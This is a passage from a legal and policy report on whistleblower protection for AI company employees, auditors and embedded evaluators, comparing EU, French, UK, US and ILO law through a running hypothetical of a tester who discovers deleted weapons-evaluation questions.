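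It is also uncertain whether a worker can go to the press if the AI Office does nothing. The Directive ties this right to the deadlines it sets for national authorities, but the office's deadlines are commitments it made itself. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had asked for a channel with the same rights as the national ones, including the option of public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets. The office seems to have matched the national deadlines, but only legislation or a court ruling could settle the rest. Until then, a worker who thinks she may need to go public would do well to report to a national authority too.

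### How member states have carried out the Directive

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass laws implementing the EU Whistleblower Directive, and most were late. The Commission took several to the EU's Court of Justice. In April 2024 the court ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 plus a daily penalty smaller than Poland's, and Luxembourg €375,000.

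*Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (EU Whistleblowing Monitor, 2026) reports that all 27 member states now have a whistleblower law, but none yet complies fully with the directive. The Commission's own review, published in July 2024, found that every state had adopted the main provisions and that a large majority had gone further than required by protecting reports about other areas of national law, according to a summary on JD Supra. The review also found weaknesses, which Koivula and Koch say lie in the range of breaches that some national laws cover and in their measures against retaliation. The Monitor reports that the Commission has taken enforcement action over late laws but not yet over such weaknesses.

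The Commission's review compared legal texts and did not examine how the laws work in practice, because they were too new. A fuller evaluation was due by 17 December 2025. It was still under way in June 2026, according to a study by the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups (EESC, 2026). So there is still no official EU-wide finding on whether workers who report under the Directive keep their jobs.

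National law matters to AI workers because Article 87 refers to a directive that each state has implemented in its own way. A worker may find that her national statute lists the old areas of EU law but not the AI Act. She can argue that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies without a national law, but she might have to win that argument in court before anybody considers her dismissal.

### The tester in Paris

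France avoids this problem because its whistleblower statute, which Parliament widened in 2022 to carry out the Directive, protects good-faith reports of any breach of EU law or of a "threat or harm to the general interest". Under the second category, the worker does not have to identify a breach.

Suppose the tester's company has an office in Paris and employs her under a French contract. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and assess and reduce their risks. A company that deleted 40 of the 200 weapons questions before the final run, and then released the model, has probably breached those duties. The exclusion for testing before release would not protect the company once the model was on the market.

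She can take the logs to her manager, the company's internal channel, a French authority or the AI Office, in any order. Her colleague in billing could do the same because, unlike SB 53, the Directive covers workers whose jobs don't involve safety. She might be able to go straight to a journalist, since a released model that helps people make biological weapons could well be a risk of irreversible damage. But a judge might disagree, especially if the AI Office could have acted within days, so going to the office first would be less risky for her.

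Three months later, her manager cuts her teamwork score from 4 to 2, and the company makes her one of 30 redundancies. She shows the court her report and her dismissal letter. The company then has to justify the lower score. Evidence that it needed to save money would not be enough, because that does not explain why it chose her. If it also cancels her unvested shares, she can claim them as a financial loss. An American parent company may have granted the shares under a contract that requires disputes to be arbitrated in California. The Directive overrides such a clause, but she may have trouble enforcing a French judgment against the parent.

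The French rule on threats would also help her in weaker cases. If the model helped only with ordinary explosives, or if the company never released it, she might not be able to name a breach of the AI Act, but she could still report a threat to the general interest. In a member state that protects only reports of lawbreaking, she would have to rely on her right to freedom of expression.

### The test for freedom of expression

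The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, and the court first set out how it applies to whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor. He lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that a senior politician was interfering in a case against four police officers. The court weighed six factors and ruled in his favour.

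The court first asked whether Guja had another effective way to raise the matter. An employee should normally go to a superior or a competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. Guja's office had no reporting procedure, and his superior had known of the letters for months without acting on them. The court then considered the public interest in the information, which was strong because the letters concerned political pressure on prosecutors. The information also had to be authentic, and a whistleblower must check it as carefully as the circumstances allow.

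*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) shows that this test can protect a worker whose complaint does not lead to a prosecution. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in a Berlin nursing home, complained repeatedly to her managers about staff shortages and then filed a criminal complaint against the company. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the company fired her. The Strasbourg court found that Germany had violated her freedom of expression, because her allegations had a factual basis and she could not have been expected to foresee how the investigation would end. It also held that a state must protect employees' freedom of expression when the employer is a company, which makes the test relevant to AI developers.

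The fourth factor is the damage to the employer, which the court weighs against the public interest. In Heinisch's case it accepted that her allegations harmed the company's reputation, but gave more weight to the care of vulnerable patients. The court then considers the employee's motive, which the Directive disregards. A person who acts out of a grudge or for money has a weaker claim before the court. Finally, the court looks at how severe the punishment was, including its effect on other employees who might speak up. Dismissal without notice, which Heinisch suffered, counts heavily against the state that allowed it.

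*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) changed several of these factors. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, after an earlier leak had exposed the companies' favourable but lawful tax arrangements in Luxembourg. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's highest formation, found by 12 votes to 5 that Luxembourg had violated his rights.

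The judges divided information of public interest into three kinds: illegal acts, acts that are reprehensible though legal, and matters that prompt debate about whether they harm the public interest. The weight of the public interest generally decreases from the first kind to the third. The judges rejected the Luxembourg court's view that the information had to be essential, new and previously unknown. They accepted that an employee may go directly to the media if the practice is lawful and part of the employer's normal business, since there may be no authority that could act on a report. They also widened the fourth factor, so courts must now count harm to clients and other outsiders as well as to the employer.

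Like Halet, AI workers often encounter a worrying practice that breaks no law. Suppose that the tester's company had lawfully decided to release a model that helps people make explosives and had told its staff that the matter was closed. Under *Halet* she could argue that only disclosure to the press might have made a difference. But the wider view of damage could count against her if she published the model's answers, because they could be used to injure people outside the company. She would have a much stronger case if she described the results and withheld the instructions.

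Relying on the test in Strasbourg is slow. A worker must first lose in her own country's courts, and her case is then against the state, since the Convention does not bind private companies. Halet won more than ten years after he passed on the documents. Moldova gave Guja his job back after the 2008 judgment but dismissed him again within weeks, and the court did not find a second violation until 2018. The test is more useful in national courts, which must take account of Strasbourg rulings when they decide dismissal cases.

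### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never implemented it. Its own whistleblower law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which Parliament inserted into general employment legislation. UK law matters to AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The British act covers some dangers that the Directive does not. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, damage to the environment, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. The danger need not be unlawful, "substantial" or "specific", so a tester in London could be protected for reporting the model's help with explosives, even if she told only her employer. To be protected when she reports to a regulator on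 the official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. The conditions for going to the press are stricter still, and she must not be acting for personal gain.

The act is weaker on proof. A dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the sole or principal reason for it. If the company really needed to cut 30 jobs, a tribunal might find that the report influenced her selection but was not the main reason, and she would lose that claim. For lesser punishments, such as the lower teamwork score, the report need only have materially influenced the decision. Compensation has no upper limit, and a worker can ask the tribunal within seven days of her dismissal to keep her pay going until the hearing. Any agreement not to make a protected disclosure is void.

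The Employment Rights Act 2025 made modest changes. Since April 2026, reports of sexual harassment have expressly counted as protected disclosures. The act will also extend the deadline for most tribunal claims from three months to six once ministers bring that part into force. A dismissed tester would then have more time to find a lawyer, but she would still have only seven days to apply to keep her pay. The act left the principal-reason test unchanged and did not create the independent Office of the Whistleblower that some peers had proposed.

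## Protection for auditors and outside evaluators

Whistleblower laws are mostly written for employees of the company that caused the problem. AI auditors, the outside people and firms who check a developer's models or its compliance with rules, usually aren't employees. The developer pays them, decides what they may see, binds them to confidentiality and can decline to hire them again, so it can punish an auditor without dismissing anybody. There is little evidence on how often outsiders report despite this. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were employees of the organisation at fault. The two clear exceptions, Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, were not auditors of the organisations they reported.

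### Three outsiders under three laws

Suppose the developer from the earlier sections hires outsiders to repeat its weapons test, and they discover the 40 deleted questions and report this to a public authority. The table shows whom each law protects, and against whom.

| Who reports | S. 1792, if enacted | SB 53 | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freelance evaluator whom the developer pays | Protected against the developer | Not protected, unless she is legally an employee | Protected against the developer |
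| An employee of an audit firm | Protected against the firm; unclear against the developer | Not protected against the firm, but section 1102.5 may apply; probably not against the developer | Protected against both |
| The audit firm itself | Probably not protected | Not protected | Protected if a person connected with it reported |

The US Senate bill, S. 1792, defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays an employee or independent contractor for work. A developer that pays a freelance auditor would therefore be her employer and could not worsen the terms of her work because of her report. Ending her contract early would break this rule, and cutting off her access to the model probably would too. The remedies fit her less well because they are designed for people with jobs. If the developer cancels a $90,000 contract after she has earned $30,000, she could ask for double the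 remaining $60,000, but it would be hard to prove what she lost on contracts the developer never offered. A freelancer who bills through her own company has a further problem because the developer pays the company, not her.

California's SB 53 protects only a "covered employee". A freelance evaluator might still qualify, because the state's Labor Code generally treats a paid worker as an employee unless the hiring company shows, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A developer that tests models every day could struggle to show that, although the code exempts many professional freelancers from this rule. The EU Whistleblower Directive covers the self-employed and lists ending a contract for services early as a form of retaliation.

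S. 1792 would prohibit an audit firm from punishing an employee who reports a developer's violation. But its protection for internal reports covers only reports to people at her own employer, so she would not be protected if she took her findings directly to the developer's head of safety.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court recognized similar protection for employees of private contractors to public companies. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a public company or its contractor to retaliate against "an employee". Two people who had worked for private companies that ran the Fidelity mutual funds claimed that their employers had punished them for raising concerns, including one about overstated expenses. The companies argued that "an employee" meant only an employee of the public company. The funds had no employees of their own, so on that reading almost nobody could have safely reported fraud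 in them. The Court ruled for the workers 6–3, citing the retaliation that outside accountants had risked at Enron. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that a babysitter could now sue a parent under the Act if the parent worked for a public company.

*Lawson* concerned a contractor's retaliation against its own staff. It did not decide what happens when the client asks the contractor to take someone off the project. S. 1792 is ambiguous on this point, because it forbids an "employer" to discriminate, even indirectly, against "a covered individual" without saying that the individual must be its own worker. SB 53's definition of a covered employee also doesn't say whose employee the person must be, but a court would probably not read it to cover a contractor's staff, since legislators deliberately took contractors out of the bill. SB 53 doesn't bind the audit firm, but section 1102.5 does.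 That section doesn't say that the lawbreaker must be the worker's own employer, and it applies even if reporting is part of the worker's job.

The audit firm has the weakest position in the United States. S. 1792 protects a "covered individual", and the Supreme Court has read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. The Directive also defines a whistleblower as a human being, but extends protection to companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. A European audit firm that lost a contract after one of its evaluators made a report could therefore challenge the loss. It might have to prove that the report caused the loss, because the Directive's presumption of retaliation mentions only the person who made the report.

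An American developer can respond to a report by dropping the evaluator's firm. For example, a firm with 12 evaluators might earn 60% of its income from one developer. If one evaluator reports the deleted questions and the developer does not renew the contract, the firm might lay off seven people, including her. She could argue that her report contributed to her dismissal, but any compensation would then come from the firm, and the developer might owe nothing even though its decision led to the layoffs. The developer could also sue the firm for breach of confidentiality. The firm would therefore have good reason to keep its staff quiet, even with S. 1792 in force.

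Bommasani and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators alongside whistleblower protection. These would shield people who test models in good faith from lawsuits or from losing their accounts. They would help researchers who test public models without a contract, but they would not require a developer to renew an auditor's contract.

### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and both protect auditors' independence more than their freedom to report. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require confidentiality.

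The auditor gives its report to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the same version to the state. The auditor has no duty to tell the state anything, and the act does not expressly exempt it from the confidentiality requirements if it chooses to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that the audit checks whether the developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe, so an auditor could find a dangerous model and still truthfully report compliance.

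SB 315 gives auditors' staff one useful protection. It amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to forbid any employer, including an audit firm, from retaliating against an employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith. The clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may even protect disclosures to the press. An evaluator who finds a danger that breaks no law has less protection, because the Whistleblower Act's danger provisions concern the practices "of the employer", and this danger comes from her employer's client.

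A California law enacted in September will require anybody who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, although a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. They may not assign anybody to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the past year, and their staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

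Any person will be able to complain to the state about a registered auditor. The state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. A developer's engineer could use this route to report an auditor who ignored the deleted questions. A developer could also encourage complaints about an auditor it found too strict, so the value of this route depends largely on how carefully the state investigates.

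AB 1405 forbids audit firms to silence or punish employees who report the firm's own breaches to the state. It does not protect them for reporting the developer, but a complaint about the firm may also reveal what the developer did. For example, if a manager tells an evaluator to leave the deleted questions out of the audit report, she can complain that the firm has broken its duty of impartiality.

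Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported AB 1405 and SB 813, which it called a companion bill. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers would then have had more to gain from a lenient certifier, which would make independence rules like AB 1405's more important. AB 1405 takes effect whether or not SB 813 does.

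### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, before any of these audits begin, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

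Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but independent funding is harder to arrange. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

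AI companies and evaluators have argued mainly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

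A right to publish does not settle whether an evaluator may give the redacted details to a government, which may need them. The federal immunity for trade secrets and the SEC's rule against impeding reports both extend to contractors, but neither requires the developer to keep the evaluator, and neither covers dangers that break no law. Evaluators may well find such dangers outside their assignment. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that evaluators verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. An evaluator who found something alarming that those claims didn't mention would need to know whom she could tell.

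Developers' own staff also need to know whether they can speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells an evaluator about a danger, because an evaluator is neither a public authority nor a colleague. S. 1792 covers reports to somebody "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, and it is unclear whether an independent evaluator qualifies. A company could remove the doubt by formally making the evaluator a recipient of internal reports and promising not to punish anyone who reports to it.

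### A duty to report or a right

Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they check, and Congress gave them a duty to report in 1995. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and management does not correct it, the auditor may have to report to the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send the SEC its report within one more business day, even if the auditor resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over the report's conclusions.

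This duty also explains why the SEC's reward programme limits payments to auditors. Dodd-Frank bars rewards for information from a required audit of accounts if the tip would conflict with Section 10A. SEC rules also exclude from rewards much of what accountants learn about clients in other legally required work, with exceptions such as when investors face substantial injury or 120 days have passed since the accountant told the audit committee. An accountant can still earn a reward for exposing her own firm. The limits stop auditors from hiding a fraud from the client and collecting money for the tip, but they do not remove protection from retaliation. An AI reward programme would need similar limits. SB 315 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, so a reward of 10–30% of that could pay an evaluator up to $300,000 if she kept her findings out of the audit and reported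 them for the reward instead.

A legal duty to report may protect an AI auditor better than a right to report, because a right leaves her with a choice. A firm that chooses to report looks disloyal, and developers can learn which firms never report and hire those. If every auditor must report the same findings, developers gain less by switching firms, and an auditor can tell her client that the law requires the report. Under a duty, a confidentiality clause cannot lawfully prevent her from reporting, and her firm's managers have reason to support her because they face penalties if they don't.

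Section 10A's record is not encouraging, however. The Government Accountability Office found that the SEC had received only about 30 such reports in the first seven years. Arthur Andersen had this duty throughout the last years of Enron. The duty depends on the auditor's own conclusions about the illegal act, so a firm that wants to keep its client can avoid reaching them. "Danger" is also harder to judge than illegality, and a vague duty could lead auditors to report everything to protect themselves. Embedded evaluators are there by invitation, and a developer that expected them to pass every serious concern to a government might show them less. Its staff might also speak less freely.

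Because of that last objection, a protected right to approach a government suits embedded evaluators better than a duty to do so. The objection is weaker for Illinois's compulsory audits, because the developer cannot refuse an audit and must hand over the materials. A narrow duty to report problems such as false safety statements and refusals of access could work there, but it would need another rule from financial audit. A public company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days, disclose recent disagreements and file a letter in which the old auditor says whether it accepts the company's account. SB 315 has no such rule, so a developer could replace an auditor who had reported it and give no reason.

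## The basis in international labour law

Whistleblower laws in California, France and the United Kingdom differ so much partly because no worldwide treaty sets out how states should protect whistleblowers. The closest substitutes are the conventions, or treaties, of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The most useful one for an AI worker is the *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982 (No. 158)*, usually called Convention 158, which forbids employers to dismiss people for complaining to the authorities. France has ratified it, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom have not.

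### How a convention binds a state

Each June, every ILO member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to a conference in Geneva. A convention passes if it wins two-thirds of their votes. Every government must then put the text before its parliament or other law-making body, normally within a year, but that body does not have to act on it. Convention 158 binds only the states that ratify it, starting twelve months after the ILO registers the ratification.

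A state that ratifies a convention must bring its own rules into line with it, which it can do through statutes, collective agreements, arbitration awards or court decisions. Some countries' courts also apply a ratified convention directly, as France's did with Convention 158. In 2005, France created a contract that let firms with up to 20 employees dismiss new staff without giving a reason during their first two years. A French union confederation complained to the ILO, whose Governing Body found in 2007 that there was no good basis for so long a period. In July 2008, days after Parliament abolished the contract, France's highest civil court ruled that it had violated the convention.

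The ILO supervises ratified conventions mainly through reports in which governments periodically explain how they apply each one. The Committee of Experts, made up of 20 independent jurists, reads the reports together with comments from unions and employers and publishes its criticisms. A committee of the annual conference questions some of the governments in public. The ILO cannot fine a state, and an individual worker cannot bring a case to it, although her union can. A dismissed tester would therefore have to rely on her own country's courts.

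Under the ILO's constitution, the International Court of Justice, not the Committee of Experts, has the final authority to interpret conventions. According to the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023), the workers' leader on the Governing Body asked in July 2023 for the court to settle a "long-standing dispute" over whether Convention 87, on freedom of association, protects the right to strike. The Committee of Experts had held for decades that it does, and employers had rejected that reading. Employers could also reject a reading of Convention 158 that they disliked.

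### What Convention 158 gives a dismissed worker

Article 4 forbids an employer to dismiss a worker without a valid reason, which must concern her capacity, her conduct or the needs of the business. In most of the United States, by contrast, a private employer may dismiss someone for any reason that no law prohibits. Article 5 lists reasons that are never valid. These include, in paragraph (c), complaining or taking part in proceedings "against an employer" over an "alleged violation of laws or regulations", or having "recourse to competent administrative authorities".

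The convention covers complaints about an "alleged" violation, so a worker keeps her protection even if the authority finds nothing wrong. A 1963 ILO recommendation covered only complaints made in good faith. The convention's drafters removed that condition because they thought it subjective, according to the ILO's *The protection of whistle-blowers in the public service sector* (2022). Unlike the EU Whistleblower Directive, the convention doesn't require reasonable belief either, so its text gives mistaken reporters more protection. An employer could still argue under Article 4 that a deliberate lie is misconduct.

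Under Article 9, a state can make the employer prove that it had a valid reason for the dismissal, let the court decide on the evidence of both sides, or combine the two. Suppose the tester's company cannot explain why her manager cut her teamwork score from 4 to 2 after her report. She would win in a state that puts the burden on the employer, but in a state that leaves the court to weigh the evidence, the result would depend on the judge. The convention has no rule for cases where her report was only one of several reasons for the dismissal. The American contributing-factor test and the Directive's presumption of retaliation both give her a clearer advantage.

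A company can hide a retaliatory dismissal among genuine redundancies. Article 9 requires courts to have the power to decide whether a dismissal was really for business reasons, but leaves each state to decide whether courts may also judge if those reasons were good enough. A court might therefore be unable to review whether a company needed to cut 30 jobs, but it must be able to decide whether a tester was dismissed because of that need.

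A worker who wins a dismissal case may not get her job back. Where a court cannot order reinstatement or finds it impracticable, Article 10 of the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention (No. 158) requires "adequate compensation" or other suitable relief, but it doesn't define "adequate". In 2017 France introduced a scale that caps compensation for most unjustified dismissals, at three and a half months' pay for somebody with two years' service. Its highest civil court held in 2022 that the scale was compatible with the convention. The cap does not apply to a whistleblower whose dismissal is void as retaliation, but that exception comes from French law, not the convention. Without it, an employee of a young AI company, where few people have long service, could win her case and receive very little.

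### Whether "authorities" covers several regulators

Article 5(c) mentions administrative "authorities" in the plural. Suppose the tester sends her logs to the authority that enforces the AI Act in her country, and then to the data protection authority, because the logs also show that the company trained the model on medical records. If the company dismissed her for the second report, she could cite the plural as evidence that the convention allows both reports.

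This argument is weak on its own, because the drafters may have used the plural simply to cover whichever body is competent in each country. The Committee of Experts does not appear to have ruled on the point.

She has a better argument that does not depend on the plural. The article protects recourse to a competent authority, and nothing in it ends that protection after one report. It does not require a worker to tell her employer first, choose between regulators or wait for one to answer before approaching another. Her second report therefore counts as "recourse" just as the first does.

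The word "competent" limits her more. She could safely approach both bodies if each had power over what she reported to it. If she also sent the logs to the competition authority, which could not act on them, the company could say that it dismissed her for that disclosure and that breaching confidentiality is misconduct. A worker often cannot tell which regulator has power over a new kind of AI danger, and the convention has no rule to protect her if she reasonably chooses the wrong one.

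There is also some doubt about what counts as recourse. The French text, which is equally authoritative, uses *recours*, which usually means a formal appeal or claim, so an employer could argue that an anonymous tip does not qualify. According to the ILO's 2022 report, the Committee of Experts has applied Article 5(c) to protect workers who act in defence of their rights. A tester who warns of a danger to the public is not obviously defending her own rights, although the article's wording does not require her to be.

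### What Convention 158 leaves out

The convention covers "employed persons", so it does not protect a freelance evaluator or an audit firm. Article 2 also lets states exclude people on fixed-term contracts, people on probation and casual workers. Testers whom an AI company hires for six months at a time may therefore have no protection under the convention, although states must guard against employers who use short contracts to avoid its requirements.

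Convention 158 deals only with dismissal. If a company halved the tester's bonus, moved her to a team with nothing to do or withheld her unvested shares, the Convention would not help her as long as she kept her job. Under the Directive, all three could count as retaliation.

Protection is less certain when the reported danger breaks no law. Under Article 5(c), a complaint has to involve an alleged violation, but recourse to an authority may not have to, because the French text treats it as a separate act. Article 5's list of invalid reasons for dismissal is also not exhaustive, so if the tester told a regulator that a lawful model was dangerous, Article 4 would still require the company to have a valid reason for dismissing her. The company would probably claim that she had leaked secrets, and the court would have to decide whether informing a regulator was misconduct.

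The convention does not mention disclosure to the press, so a worker who talks to a journalist would depend on the general rule in Article 4 and on her right to freedom of expression. It also does not clearly cover a report to a manager, because a complaint "against an employer" suggests one made to somebody else. This gap is serious because many whistleblowers first report inside the organisation. A company could dismiss the tester as soon as she told her manager about the deleted questions, before she had approached any authority, and Article 5(c) might not apply.

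### Other ILO conventions that help

Convention 190, adopted in 2019, is the only ILO convention that explicitly mentions whistle-blowers. Article 10 requires states to protect complainants, victims, witnesses and whistle-blowers from retaliation. According to the ILO's report, this protection applies only to disclosures about the violence and harassment that the convention covers, so it would not extend to a report about biological weapons. However, the convention defines harassment to include threats and conduct likely to cause economic harm, and it protects workers whatever their contract, including contractors and people who have left their jobs. If a manager threatened to ruin a freelance evaluator's career because of her safety report, the convention would protect her complaint about the threat.

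Article 15 of Convention 81 (1947) forbids labour inspectors to hold any interest in the firms they inspect or to reveal trade secrets, even after they leave the service. They must also treat the source of any complaint as "absolutely confidential" and must not let the employer know that a complaint prompted their visit. This last duty protects complainants better than most confidentiality rules do, because an employer that learns of a complaint can often guess who made it. An AI regulator could copy it by mixing visits that follow a tip with routine ones. Labour inspectors could rarely act on the tester's report, since their job is to enforce the law on working conditions.

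Convention 155 of 1981, on safety at work, protects workers from disciplinary measures for actions they properly take under the national safety policy. It also protects them from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Suppose an AI company runs a laboratory to check whether its model's biological advice works. The second protection would cover a technician who stops work because a safety cabinet is leaking, but not the tester at her desk, because the danger she has found threatens other people.

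Conventions 87 and 98 protect unions. Convention 98 forbids employers to dismiss workers or "otherwise prejudice" them for union membership or activities, so unlike Convention 158 it also covers punishments short of dismissal. A union can advise a worker before she reports and raise the matter in its own name, so that the company does not learn who noticed the problem. It can also negotiate an internal reporting channel in a collective agreement. The ILO's report quotes the European professional staff union Eurocadres, which considers unions "ideally placed" to negotiate good practice and hold organisations to account.

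Union rights mostly concern working conditions, which limits the protection they give whistleblowers. American labour law protects collective action by employees whether or not they have a union. But in 2004 the National Labor Relations Board found that a nursing home could lawfully punish nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because the call concerned the patients and not the nurses' own conditions. AI staff who warned together about a model's effect on the public could lose a case on the same ground.

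### What ratification changes

About 35 states have ratified Convention 158, including France, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Australia. UNHCR's *ILO Convention C158* lists Australia as a party since 1993 with no reservations. Australian legislation repeats the words of Article 5(c) almost exactly, so a worker there can rely on them directly in court. Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea are not parties, and neither are the three countries with the most prominent AI developers.

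American policy is to ratify a labour convention only if existing law already complies. Article 4 of Convention 158 requires a valid reason for dismissal, and almost all states fall short of it because they allow dismissal without one. Montana is an exception, requiring good cause once a probationary period ends. The United States has ratified 14 ILO conventions, but not 81, 87, 98, 155 or 190. A tester in San Francisco cannot use any of these treaties in court. Convention 158 would cover her only if she worked in a country that has ratified it, such as France.

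All ILO members accept some duties without ratifying a convention. Under a 1998 declaration, they must respect the principles behind the ILO's fundamental conventions, which include Conventions 87 and 98. In 2022 the ILO added a safe and healthy working environment to these principles, which made Convention 155 fundamental too. *The recognition of occupational safety and health as a fundamental principle* reports that delegates generally hailed the change as historic. But members must respect only the principles, not each article, and the ILO follows up mostly by asking governments for reports.

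Freedom of association has a stronger procedure. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association accepts complaints against any member state, and unions have brought several against the United States. The Committee's members sit in a personal capacity, and nobody from the accused state may take part or be in the room (ILO, 2023). The Committee has called for the protection of union leaders who reported irregularities or corruption in Zimbabwe and Guatemala. It can only make recommendations, and it would not take up the case of a tester who acted alone.

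Some states have accepted the words of Article 5(c) through the Council of Europe's revised Social Charter of 1996. The Charter requires a valid reason for dismissal, and its appendix copies the ILO's text on complaints and recourse to authorities. Ireland has not ratified Convention 158 but has accepted this part of the Charter, which matters because several American AI companies run their European businesses from Dublin.

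More ratifications of Convention 158 look unlikely. Employers have long argued that it discourages hiring, and the ILO's review of its older standards reached no agreed conclusion on it. Brazil ratified it in 1995 and withdrew the next year. States may withdraw only during a one-year window every ten years. The latest window ran from November 2025 to November 2026, and the next opens in 2035.

### The attempt to write a whistleblower standard

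Public Services International (PSI), a worldwide federation of public-sector unions, tried to fill the gap with a new standard. In late 2015 the Governing Body received PSI's proposal that the annual conference draft rules to secure the independence, impartiality and protection of certain public workers, especially those who fight corruption. At the same session, it chose violence at work as the subject of a new treaty, which became Convention 190 four years later. ILO officials considered PSI's subject "emerging" and suggested that experts examine it first.

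In 2019 the ILO published a working paper in which Iheb Chalouat, Carlos Carrión-Crespo and Margherita Licata found that states took very different approaches to whistleblower law in public services and finance. The Governing Body then agreed to hold a technical meeting in Geneva from 26 to 30 September 2022, with interested governments, eight employers' representatives and eight workers' representatives. Whistleblowing International Network's *ILO Technical meeting on the protection of whistleblowers in the public service* reports 113 participants, including observers from the network and from the anti-corruption group Transparency International.

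Unions and campaigners wanted the meeting to lead to binding rules. A month earlier, the network had described it in *The International Labour Organization call meeting on whistleblower protection* (2022) as a step towards an ILO standard. Eurocadres' *ILO seeks new measures for whistleblower protection in the public sector* promised to share experience of the EU Directive, and a Latin American union of auditors and inspectors had asked for workers to get help before they file a report. Employers had less to gain. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) told members in *ILO Technical Meeting on the protection of whistleblowers* (2022) that the meeting was highly relevant to them even though it was limited to the public sector. A rule for civil servants could easily become a model for rules covering companies.

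Many governments were reluctant to let staff report to outsiders. The ILO's report for the meeting calls external reporting one of the most controversial issues in drafting national laws, because public bodies prefer to handle complaints themselves.

The meeting's conclusions accommodated all of them. The meeting asked the ILO to gather statistics and compare national practice, so that the Governing Body could decide on "the acknowledged need for future action and discussion". It also stressed that protection should fit each country's circumstances, which suits governments that don't want a uniform rule. *Protecting whistle-blowers in the public service* (Roche, 2025) reproduces the conclusions' list of things that effective protection may include. The list includes independent advice from workers' organisations, which the unions wanted, and a definition of the burden of proof, but doesn't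 specify who should carry it. It also includes the "provision or prohibition" of rewards, which lets a state pay whistleblowers or forbid it.

The Governing Body asked the ILO's director-general to keep the recommendations in mind when planning future work. One result was Roche's survey, published by the ILO in February 2025, which rates the laws of 67 states on 14 points. Only five states have comprehensive laws on every point, and four of those passed theirs between 2022 and 2024. Of the 67 states, 49 protect a report made in good faith or on reasonable belief without further conditions. Only 18 protect reports whether made inside the organisation, to an official body or to outsiders such as the press, while 34 protect only reports to an official body.

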